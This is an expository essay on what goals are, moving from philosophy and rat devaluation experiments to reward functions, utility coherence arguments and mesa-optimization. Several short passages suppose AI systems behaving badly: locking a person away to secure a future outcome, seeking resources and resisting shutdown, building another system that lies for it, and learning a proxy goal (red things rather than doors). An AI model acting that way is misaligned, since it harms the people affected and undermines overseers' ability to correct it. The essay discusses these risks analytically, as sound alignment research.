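If Wilson or Sehon is right, the architect's goal can explain her drawings without being a state inside her. Both can accept that something in her brain moved her hand. A researcher who wants to know what produces the behaviour of a rat or a machine will still look for present causes, and may well find representations among them. But on the non-causal view, finding such a cause is not the same as finding the goal.

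### The wanting and the thing wanted

"The architect's goal" can mean either her desire for a cathedral or the cathedral itself. The desire is a state of her brain that may have begun when she was thirty, while the cathedral would be made of stone and seat two thousand people. The brain state is the vehicle, and the existence of such a cathedral is its content. The argument from outcomes that never happen shows at most that she must have the vehicle, not that she is trying to produce something in her head.

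This partly reconciles Abel and Ho, who say goals are cognitive states, with those who say goals are states of the world, because each side can be describing one part of the same arrangement. But "state of the world" then has to include possible states that never become actual.

Content does not by itself make a representation a goal. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. By the end, the two pieces of paper may carry the same words. Suppose the list says "butter" but the man buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word.

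Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire or an intention. A wall thermometer and a thermostat's dial differ in the same way. So finding a representation of an outcome in a brain or a neural network isn't enough to establish that it is a goal, because the representation might be a record like the detective's.

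Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, doubt that description and desire can be separated so cleanly. Standard models of learning from reward describe the situation in one component and evaluate it in another. Amir and colleagues prefer an idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group various objects together as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. In their example, someone walking to a park can treat every route as the same until they also want coffee, and then they distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't. A goal can therefore shape which differences an agent represents. Description and desire still differ in direction of fit, though, since a walker who sorts routes by café can be wrong about where the café is.

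Having a goal also differs from picturing an outcome. Someone who goes back to check the stove may vividly picture the kitchen on fire because they want to prevent it. The architect still has her goal when she is asleep and picturing nothing. Her goal is a standing state that leads her to think and act in certain ways when she is awake and the occasion arises. Similarly, the dial stays set to 20 °C on a warm day, even though the heating is off.

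### What rats do when the food turns bad

Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food. It may press because it represents the food and wants it. Or rewards may have strengthened a link between the box it is in and pressing, as the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in his law of effect, so that the rat presses without representing the outcome. People act in both ways. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of someone who turns on a light because they want to read, or who flicks the switch automatically when they enter a dark room, even after the switch has broken.

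Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, devised a way to tell these apart. Hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The researchers then gave one group of rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Illness after eating produces such aversions, and experimenters usually cause the illness by injecting lithium chloride.

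Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, which psychologists call an *extinction test*. If pressing had produced the bad food, a rat might have learned on the spot to stop. Without food, it could rely only on what it had learned earlier. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

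Every rat had come to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box can't easily explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received food that it disliked, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was no longer worth having. A link between the box and pressing, with no information about the food, would have left the pressing unchanged. The result is good evidence that these rats acted from a represented outcome, and it gives the last step of the argument some of the support that reasoning alone doesn't provide.

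The reduction was only partial, however. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a page of lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, asks why a rat that no longer wants the food presses at all. Butterfill answers that two processes can guide the same action at once. One represents the outcome and slows the pressing when the outcome loses its value, while the other is a habit that keeps the pressing going.

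After longer training, habit can control the behavior. Nelson describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 rewards before making the food aversive. In the extinction test, where pressing produced no food, the rats with 100 rewards pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but those with 500 pressed as much as ever. The rats with 500 rewards had also acquired the aversion, because they cut back once pressing produced the food again. The two groups had behaved alike during training, and the difference in what guided them appeared only after the food lost its value.

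Habit formation depends on more than the number of rewards. Rats form habits sooner when rewards depend on elapsed time than when they depend on the number of presses. In experiments with several actions and several rewards, rats stayed sensitive to the food's value even after extensive training. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training.

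Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, proposes that rats form a habit when they stop paying attention to what they are doing. In one of his laboratory's experiments, rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. About 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when a lever is available continuously, but after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less once the food had become aversive. Many of the tones had ended without a reward. When the researchers arranged for every tone to bring one, the rats did form a habit. Bouton also reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed control, so rats evidently still represent the outcome after a habit has formed.

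A rat's goals can also lag behind what it has learned. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats became ill immediately after drinking it, and others only six hours later, which was too long a delay to put them off it. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, rats reduced the first action after they had tasted the sugar again and found it unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action further from the reward depends on the value the rat has experienced. A rat may therefore keep working towards something it would now dislike, because its goal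 representation has not yet changed.

For Dickinson, an action is goal-directed only if the animal is sensitive both to the outcome's value and to whether the action causes the outcome. Nelson reports a test in which pressing one of two levers began to delay a sugar reward. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to hold back from pressing that lever, but rats that had earned 360 kept pressing both. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal could act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn what causes what. He also doubts that any list of behavioural criteria will settle every case, because the link between representations and behaviour is too indirect.

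*Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) provides some evidence about where the representation has its effect. It reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, could still press the lever, but the value of the food did not influence their pressing, even after little training.

### Goal-models

Even if a rat acts from a represented outcome, the experiments reveal little about what form the representation takes. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that it is a *goal-model*. This is the same type of thing as a *world-model*, an agent's inner model of how things are, except that it represents how the agent wants things to be. Ngo takes the idea from predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. In this theory,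 beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, while goals mainly "predict" what it will do.

Ngo contrasts goal-models, which are local but deep, with utility functions, which he calls global but shallow. A utility function has to score every possible state of the world, so the usual examples depend on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. A goal-model can be more detailed. For example, the architect of a great cathedral has an ideal in which each part fits with the others, and can tell which change would bring a design closer to it. She may not know how many points a design deserves, or whether she would prefer a 40% chance of one cathedral to a 60% chance of another. Similarly, a rocket locked onto a target keeps checking whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

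This works best for an agent that is already near its goal. A schoolchild who wants to run a large company has to choose among plans before steering towards it. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by steering their picture of themselves instead. Someone who thinks "I'm a good person" picks goals that fit this picture and avoids evidence against it.

One reader of the post compares goal-models to *intensional* meaning and utility functions to *extensional* meaning. Gottlob Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but pick it out in different ways. Venus is the extension of both phrases, and the way each phrase picks it out is its intension. In programming, a function's extension is a table of every input with its output, and its intension is the source code. A utility function is like the table, and a goal-model is like the code. One can sometimes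 work out preferences from a goal-model, though perhaps only partial or approximate ones.

The reader thinks the code is especially useful when an agent discovers that something its goal depended on doesn't exist. Suppose the architect learns that the saint her cathedral honours never lived. A table that scores cathedrals by how well they honour him offers no guidance. If her goal-model also includes why the saint mattered, she may be able to dedicate the building to someone else and carry on. The comparison is a reason to ask how an agent represents its goal as well as what it prefers, but it doesn't show that utility functions are the wrong description. A machine that computes utilities also has source code, and two machines with identical preferences may compute them very differently.

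Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is. The account also leaves direction of fit unexplained, so it is unclear what makes a goal-model a goal if it is the same type of thing as a world-model. In a reply to a reader, he says that both kinds of model predict observations and actions, and that they differ mainly in emphasis. A difference in emphasis hardly seems enough to distinguish the architect's hope for a cathedral from a confident prediction that somebody will build one.

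Another reader gives the example of a *decision transformer*, a model trained to predict recordings of agents, such as players of Atari games. To make it play, a programmer has it predict the next move of a player who eventually wins, and a program carries out that move. It plays decently without a utility function, although it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win. The trained model only predicts. Winning becomes a goal because the programmer supplies it as a condition and the predictions control the moves, so the direction of fit comes from how the whole system uses the model.

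### Desires as thoughts with positive valence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, offers an account of what turns a thought about an outcome into a desire. In a series of posts begun in 2023, he uses *valence* to mean a signal by which the brain marks its current thought as good or bad. If the valence is positive, the brain keeps the thought, and if the thought is of doing something now, the person does it. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another. Valence in this sense differs from pleasure. The thought of getting up at four to catch a flight can have positive valence and get someone out of bed without being pleasant.

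On this account, wanting a cathedral means that the thought of it has positive valence. The thought of a burning kitchen also represents an outcome, but its valence is negative, so Byrnes can explain why picturing an outcome is not the same as wanting it. He also explains how wanting leads directly to action. Plans that involve the cathedral gain some of its appeal, and the architect sits down to draw when the thought of drawing right away is more appealing than the alternatives. The account fits the rats that had to taste the sugar again before they stopped working for it, if we suppose that the thought of sugar kept its old valence until then.

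Byrnes's account has more difficulty with the sleeping architect, because she isn't thinking of the cathedral and so the valence signal has no thought to mark. Byrnes could say that her goal is her brain's learned tendency to give the thought of the cathedral positive valence whenever it occurs. That seems reasonable, but it makes the goal a standing disposition, and the thought with positive valence is then only one of its effects. Valence also doesn't explain what makes the thought about a building. Since the signal attaches to the thought, there is also a question of whether an agent built this way could come to prefer believing it has succeeded to actually succeeding.

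Daydreams are a problem too. Someone can enjoy imagining a prize for years and never enter the competition. Byrnes can explain this by saying that the thought of winning has positive valence but the thought of filling in the entry form doesn't. It is less clear whether he should say that winning is a goal the person never acts on because of the form, or that it was never a goal.

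## What a goal can be about

A goal can be about a final state of the world or about how someone reaches it. If an architect's goal is to build a cathedral, a photograph of the finished building is enough to show that she achieved it. If someone wants to cross a park without stepping on the grass, a photograph of them at the far gate isn't enough, because they could look the same there whether they kept to the path or cut across the lawn.

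Keeping a promise is similar, since a snapshot of Friday evening might show that Ann has received £100 but not that somebody had promised it to her on Monday. Ngo gives the example of a writer who wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. The world may never contain enough information at any one moment to settle whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier years could be lost or false.

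If a "state of the world" means the world at one moment, some target outcomes are not states of the world. A goal can be about several broader kinds of outcome.

### From final states to policies

Classical planning is an old branch of AI in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. Abel and Ho note that the goal is typically a condition that any state of affairs either meets or fails, such as "the walker is at the far gate", which is true of both walkers.

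A programmer could add "and has not stepped on the grass" to the goal, but then the state has to include a record of the walk. In a computer model, the record can be a variable that changes from 0 to 1 at the first step on the grass and never changes back. In a real park, it might be footprints, which a walker can rake over. Raking them over would satisfy a goal about footprints but not the original goal.

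A utility function over states replaces the yes-or-no condition with numbers. It might give 10 for being at the gate by noon, 6 for getting there later and 0 for still being in the park. An agent can use these numbers to weigh a fast, risky route against a slow, safe one, but the two walkers still get the same score if they arrive at the same time.

A reward function can distinguish them because the agent collects reward as it goes. If each step onto the grass loses the agent 100 points and reaching the gate earns 10, the walker who cut across the lawn ends up with a lower total, without any record of the route. Reward functions are usually *Markov*, which means that the reward for a step depends only on that step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on anything earlier. This makes the promise harder to handle, because paying Ann on Friday keeps a promise only if there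 was one on Monday, and Friday's step doesn't include what happened on Monday.

A utility function over *histories* scores a whole course of events, so it can value Friday's payment differently depending on what happened on Monday. It can also give a high score only to histories in which someone reads the writer's book every year.

Preferences over policies are even broader, because a policy includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Two people might walk the same dry path every day of their lives, though only one would have crossed the lawn if the path had flooded. Their policies differ even though their histories are the same. Someone who wants to be reliable, and not just to have behaved well so far, may care about that difference.

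### One goal in two forms

Abel and Ho compare these options to languages. Linguists separate the form of a sentence from its meaning, and two sentences with different grammar can describe the same event. Goals can also differ in form but mean roughly the same thing. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to similar behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of every restaurant to avoid.

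Abel and Ho apply this to *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn from reward. The form of the goal is the reward numbers and the rule for adding them up, and its meaning is the resulting preference over policies.

They illustrate a change of form with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she also rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. If that is the whole scheme, she earns the most rewards by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. She can prevent this by also penalising herself for getting slower.

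The general method is *potential-based reward shaping*, which Abel and Ho credit to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Let γ be a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Choose any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each state, such as the runner's current fitness. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

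γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run starting in s₀, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each new term cancels part of the one before, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change. The runner's training plans also rank the same as before, though someone who read only her list of rewards might think she had a second goal, daily improvement.

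Abel and Ho show that ignoring a goal's form and identifying it with the behaviour that best achieves it causes a problem when goals are combined. Suppose a rat sometimes wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and sometimes the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat now wants all three pieces, averaging the two routes could take it straight to the big cheese and past both small ones. The rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a route.

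### A goal that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a designer can always convey a task through reward. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent that maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can describe her task as a *set of acceptable policies*. A policy's *value* is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from following it from the starting state. A reward function expresses the task if the acceptable policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. They also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

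"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward function. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the state is just the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable and so is always going east, but mixing the two isn't.

A smaller case proves the point. An agent moves between states 1 and 2, and in each it can take action L or action R. Its actions don't affect which state comes next. LR is the policy that takes L in state 1 and R in state 2, and the other three policies are named in the same way. A policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in the two states, so only LR and RL are acceptable.

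Let w₁ and w₂ be the number of visits the agent can expect to make to each state, with later visits discounted. Since the actions don't affect where the agent goes, all four policies have the same w₁ and w₂. Let r(1,L) be the expected reward for taking L in state 1, and so on. The values are:

- V(LR) = w₁r(1,L) + w₂r(2,R)
- V(RL) = w₁r(1,R) + w₂r(2,L)
- V(LL) = w₁r(1,L) + w₂r(2,L)
- V(RR) = w₁r(1,R) + w₂r(2,R)

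The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR). If LR and RL both had higher values than LL and RR, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones, even on the looser standard. For example, if w₁ and w₂ are both 1 and Alice gives one point for L in state 1 and one for R in state 2, LR has a value of 2, LL and RR each have a value of 1, and RL has a value of 0.

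Abel and colleagues add that no Markov reward can express this task, whatever the discount factor and even if the actions affect the next state. This is because whether L is right in state 1 depends on what the agent does in state 2, and a Markov reward for a step in one state can't depend on the agent's action in the other.

Abel and colleagues tested random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single function works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment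 Bob will be in before she can choose a reward function for him.

The two-state goal is clear, and a reward function with a little memory can express it, for example by giving a point whenever the agent's action differs from the last one it took in the other state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that *reward machines*, which add this kind of memory, can express the same ordering of policies. So can linear temporal logic, a notation for goals about when things happen. But if the policies and the environment involve no chance, a temporal logic formula can only divide policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst.

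### When reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which this is true. It treats a goal as a preference over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories.

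Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which the agent prefers.
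- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function over histories such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. A suitable reward function therefore always exists, but it may depend on the agent's entire past.

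For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any step t and any two histories A and B that might follow it. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

They proved that a Markov reward function whose discount can vary from step to step captures a preference if and only if the preference meets all five conditions.

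The two-state goal violates the fifth. After L in state 1, the agent should prefer R in state 2, but after R in state 1 it should prefer L. Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a later preference but can't reverse it. Promises have the same structure. Whether someone should pay £100 to Ann or to Ben on Friday depends on which of them they promised it to.

Dislike of risk can also violate the fifth condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it will choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. An agent that maximises one reward while keeping another above some average level can violate two of the earlier conditions, independence and continuity.

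Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities. This rules out preferring one of the two people on the dry path to the other. Abel and colleagues had given a similar example, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state the agent never reaches.

None of this makes it irrational to keep a promise. The fifth condition determines when rewards need no memory. Such rewards are convenient for the algorithms that learn from them, but an ordinary goal can fail to meet the condition.

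### Any behaviour maximises something

Utility functions over histories can represent keeping a promise, but they can also represent any other behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 with a simple construction. He lists what an agent would do after every possible history, then defines a utility function that adds 1 whenever the agent does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. Any agent maximises the function built this way from its own behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

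Shah was responding to the argument that any sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals, since a system that violates the conditions of rational choice will sometimes act against its own preferences. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system's behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

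Going back to Markov rewards doesn't solve the problem. If a creature's twitches depend only on its current state, a reward of 1 for the usual twitch in each state makes its policy optimal. In the two-state case, one point for L in state 1 and one for R in state 2 made LR the only optimal policy. The proof only ruled out favouring LR and RL together. Markov rewards therefore can't express some goals that can be stated in one sentence, but they still let us attribute a goal to a twitching creature.

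Ngo uses a traveller to show that whether preferences are transitive can depend on what counts as an outcome. She pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about which city she is in, her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. But if she cares about histories, she may simply enjoy round trips, which is consistent with transitivity.

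Restricting preferences to states doesn't fully remove this freedom either. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories, so strictly speaking she never returns to the same state, and no series of choices could prove her inconsistent. An observer can call her trip a circle only by deciding that her age and memories don't matter.

A common reply is that developers train AI systems on results, and a system that spends its resources going round in circles will usually get worse results. This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to pursue recognisable goals, but it depends on how people train AI and doesn't follow from the conditions of rational choice.

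### Preferences about the future

Byrnes separates preferences over future states from all other preferences. A preference over future states, like the architect's, is about how the world turns out some time after the agent acts. Other preferences can be about how something happens or what the agent is doing now, such as keeping off the grass.

The difference matters because an agent that cares only about the distant future will treat everything that happens before then as a means. Suppose an AI system's only preference is that a certain person ends up with power. Its best plan might be to lock that person up somewhere safe until the time comes. If it also preferred that the person remain free throughout, it would have a reason to reject this plan.

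Byrnes argues that the usual case for expecting powerful AI systems to seek resources and resist shutdown needs a separate premise, that these systems care about outcomes. Competence alone doesn't imply this, since a system could be extremely good at satisfying a desire to act at random without planning ahead. He still expects future powerful systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, partly because developers already train systems that way.

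An agent's preferences about its own actions may not restrain it much. Someone who is disgusted by picking up insects may be happy for a friend to do it, and may wish to lose the disgust if it gets in the way of something important. Similarly, an AI system that preferred not to lie might have no objection to building another system that lies for it. A preference that nobody lies would be harder to get around, but it concerns the course of events and not just the system's own actions.

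### How wide a target outcome should be

Some goals, such as keeping a promise or walking across a park, are about a whole course of events, so target outcomes have to include courses of events. Preferences over policies add something only when two agents would act differently in some situation. But if any course of events can be a target, attributing a goal to a system is informative only if it helps us predict what the system will do.

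In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays well and the second plays badly. Anyone who thought the first program was trying to win could have predicted how it would play under the new rules. One could also say that the second program is trying to follow its table, and it will keep doing so, but nobody can use this "goal" to predict its moves without already having the table.

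Shah would count human well-being as a goal but not "follow this particular policy", and he says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. A reasonable working rule is that an outcome counts as a goal only if an observer can describe it without listing the behaviour it explains, and before seeing how the system acts in a new situation.

"Cross the park without stepping on the grass" meets this standard. If the gardeners sow grass over part of the path, an observer who attributes this goal to the walker will expect the walker to go around. If the walker goes straight across, the observer was wrong about the goal. A utility function built from the walker's own footsteps can't be proved wrong this way, because the observer can always rebuild it to include the latest ones.

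## The purpose of a system and the mechanism behind its behaviour

Somebody who writes a lookup table for noughts and crosses presumably wants a program that never loses. The table serves that purpose, but it only lists a move for each position and contains no description of winning. So we can know what a system is for without knowing what it represents as its aim or how it works.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated such questions by explaining information-processing machines at three levels, using a cash register as an example. At the *computational* level, the register adds, and addition suits the job because it gives the total a customer owes. At the *algorithmic* level, it represents prices in some notation, such as decimal digits, and follows a procedure, such as adding the columns from the right and carrying. At the *implementation* level, cogs or transistors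 carry out the procedure. An old register and a new one can produce the same totals with different procedures and parts.

Marr's computational level includes a system's purpose because it covers why a computation suits the task. The cash register in his example represents only prices and totals, not the reason for adding them.

Biologists separate purpose from mechanism by distinguishing evolutionary causes from immediate ones. In 1961, Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. The immediate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that night. The evolutionary cause was that warblers live on insects, so a warbler that stayed for the winter would starve. Both explanations can be correct, but the evolutionary one gives no reason to think the bird foresees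 hunger.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about people in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to calories, which were scarce. The same taste now leads people to ice cream in countries where extra calories do harm. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would refuse a cookie unless they were starving. Natural selection favoured the taste because it helped people reproduce, but it didn't give them the aim of reproducing.

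Yudkowsky distinguishes a screwdriver's cause, shape, consequences and meaning. The cause is a designer who imagined turning screws, and the shape is the metal and the handle. The consequences may include a cut hand if the blade slips. The meaning depends on the user, who might be a murderer looking for a weapon or a child who wants a chisel. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. Similarly, an engineer who took a system apart could find its mechanism, and perhaps a goal representation, but would need to know its history to be sure of its purpose.

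Maximising fitness and carrying out adaptations fit together as an account of where the taste came from, since the first is why organisms behave as they do and the second is how. One could therefore object that the choice between them is false, but they make different predictions about a new environment. An organism that aimed at fitness would change its diet once food became plentiful. People do still think when they act on the taste. Someone who wants chocolate represents it and plans how to get it, but has no thought that matches the evolutionary purpose.

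### The purpose of a system is what it does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer argued in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that the purpose of a system is what it does, rather than what its designer intended. He saw no point in claiming that a system is for something it constantly fails to do. He gave the example of a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage could fix the old ones. The company might have described this as a way to tie up less money in parts, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying them. He conceded that such examples could be absurd, and thought they supported his view that observers attribute purposes to systems.

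The maxim is useful as a rule about evidence. If a company claims to put safety first but has a high accident rate year after year, the accidents are better evidence of how it works than its mission statement is. But as a definition, the maxim faces Bedau's objection about faulty systems, because if a system's purpose were whatever it does, nothing could ever malfunction. The definition would also imply that a fire extinguisher left unused on a wall for twenty years has no purpose except to hang there.

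It also doesn't specify which effect is the purpose, since the parts network burns diesel and employs drivers as well as delaying repairs. One could test this by interfering with one effect at a time, as with the woodpecker's wood chips. Suppose somebody offered the company a free way to deliver parts overnight. If it accepted and deliveries stayed fast, the delays were a side effect. If it accepted but then found new ways to slow deliveries down, something in the company was probably maintaining the delays, which would be evidence of a target outcome, whatever the founders had intended.

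### Three players of noughts and crosses

The searching player in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses an algorithm called *minimax*. It considers each legal move, each reply, each reply to that, and so on until every possible game has ended. It scores a finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then it works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that could follow if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. The program then makes the move with the highest score.

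A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A programmer could run minimax once on each position that can arise, store the moves in a table and delete the algorithm. A program that used the table would play exactly as one that runs minimax before every move. In Marr's terms, the two compute the same function with different algorithms.

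The searching program can handle Shah's reversed rules, under which three in a row loses, only because it reads the rules before it searches. A minimax player with the old scoring fixed in its code would search just as thoroughly under the new rules, but it would still count three in a row as a win, get it whenever it could, and lose. It would make exactly the same moves as the table, so reversing the rules can't distinguish this player from the table.

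A different change can distinguish the fixed-score player from the table. Suppose an experimenter sets up a board that never occurs in a normal game, with two crosses in a row, no noughts, and crosses to move. The fixed-score player will complete the row, but the table has no entry for the position. The rule-reading player represents winning under whatever rules apply, the fixed-score player represents three in a row, and the table represents neither. All three have the same purpose and the same record in ordinary games.

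A reader of Shah's post suggested that the table's goal-directedness was involved in making the table. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the table's behaviour from all possible behaviours, but said that this goal need not be inside the system. It belongs to the programmer and is the table's purpose.

Shah distinguishes having a goal from searching, though. A program that searched for actions whose names begin with "A" would not have a goal in the usual sense. He also thinks many people are goal-directed even though no goal built into their brains selects their actions.

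### Which predictions need the mechanism

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness. A system is *behaviourally* goal-directed if attributing a goal to it predicts its actions better than other explanations do. It is *mechanistically* goal-directed if attributing a goal to it predicts its internal structure, roughly because the system divides into a goal and a process that pursues it. In his analogy, someone who tends to tell the truth is behaviourally honest, but is mechanistically honest only if they value telling the truth.

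Xu conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed if their goals are complicated enough and their surroundings varied enough. Games give this some support. A table listing a good move for every position is easy to store for noughts and crosses but far too large for chess, so a program that plays chess well from unfamiliar positions must compute its moves. It might still do so with many rules of thumb rather than by searching for checkmate. Xu leaves open how much such rules can achieve.

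He also says that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and gives the example of a maze-solver that could either follow good rules of thumb or search systematically. A commenter objects that these two would behave alike only in the mazes somebody has tested. The commenter adds that if two mechanisms did produce the same behaviour everywhere, the difference between them wouldn't matter.

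The objection helps to identify when a prediction depends on the mechanism. Knowing that a player never loses is enough to bet on the next ordinary game of noughts and crosses. The mechanism matters when circumstances change in a way that no test has covered, as they did with the reversed rules. Behavioural tests could provide the same information, but somebody has to think of the right test first, and knowing the mechanism makes that easier.

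We also need to know the mechanism to predict what changing the system itself would do. Swapping the signs of the scores in the fixed-score player would make it play to lose in every position, while changing one entry in the table would affect only one position. A researcher who plans to correct an AI system by editing or retraining it has to know which of these cases it more closely resembles.

### Objectives that training produces

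Machine learning makes these questions harder because nobody writes the system's behaviour by hand. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, so that the network scores better on some measure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what training optimizes it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything.

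*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. By this definition, both minimax players are optimizers and the table isn't.

The training algorithm is an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*, and they call the measure it optimizes the *base objective*. If it produces a network that also searches among options, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the standard it uses to rank those options is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is one that did well in training. The *behavioral objective* is what a system appears to optimize, judging by its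 behaviour. Even a bottle cap has the trivial behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

These terms divide the task of getting an AI system to do what people want into two problems. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match the programmers' intentions, and *inner alignment* means making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an agent that earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze. During training, every door is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn the point. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

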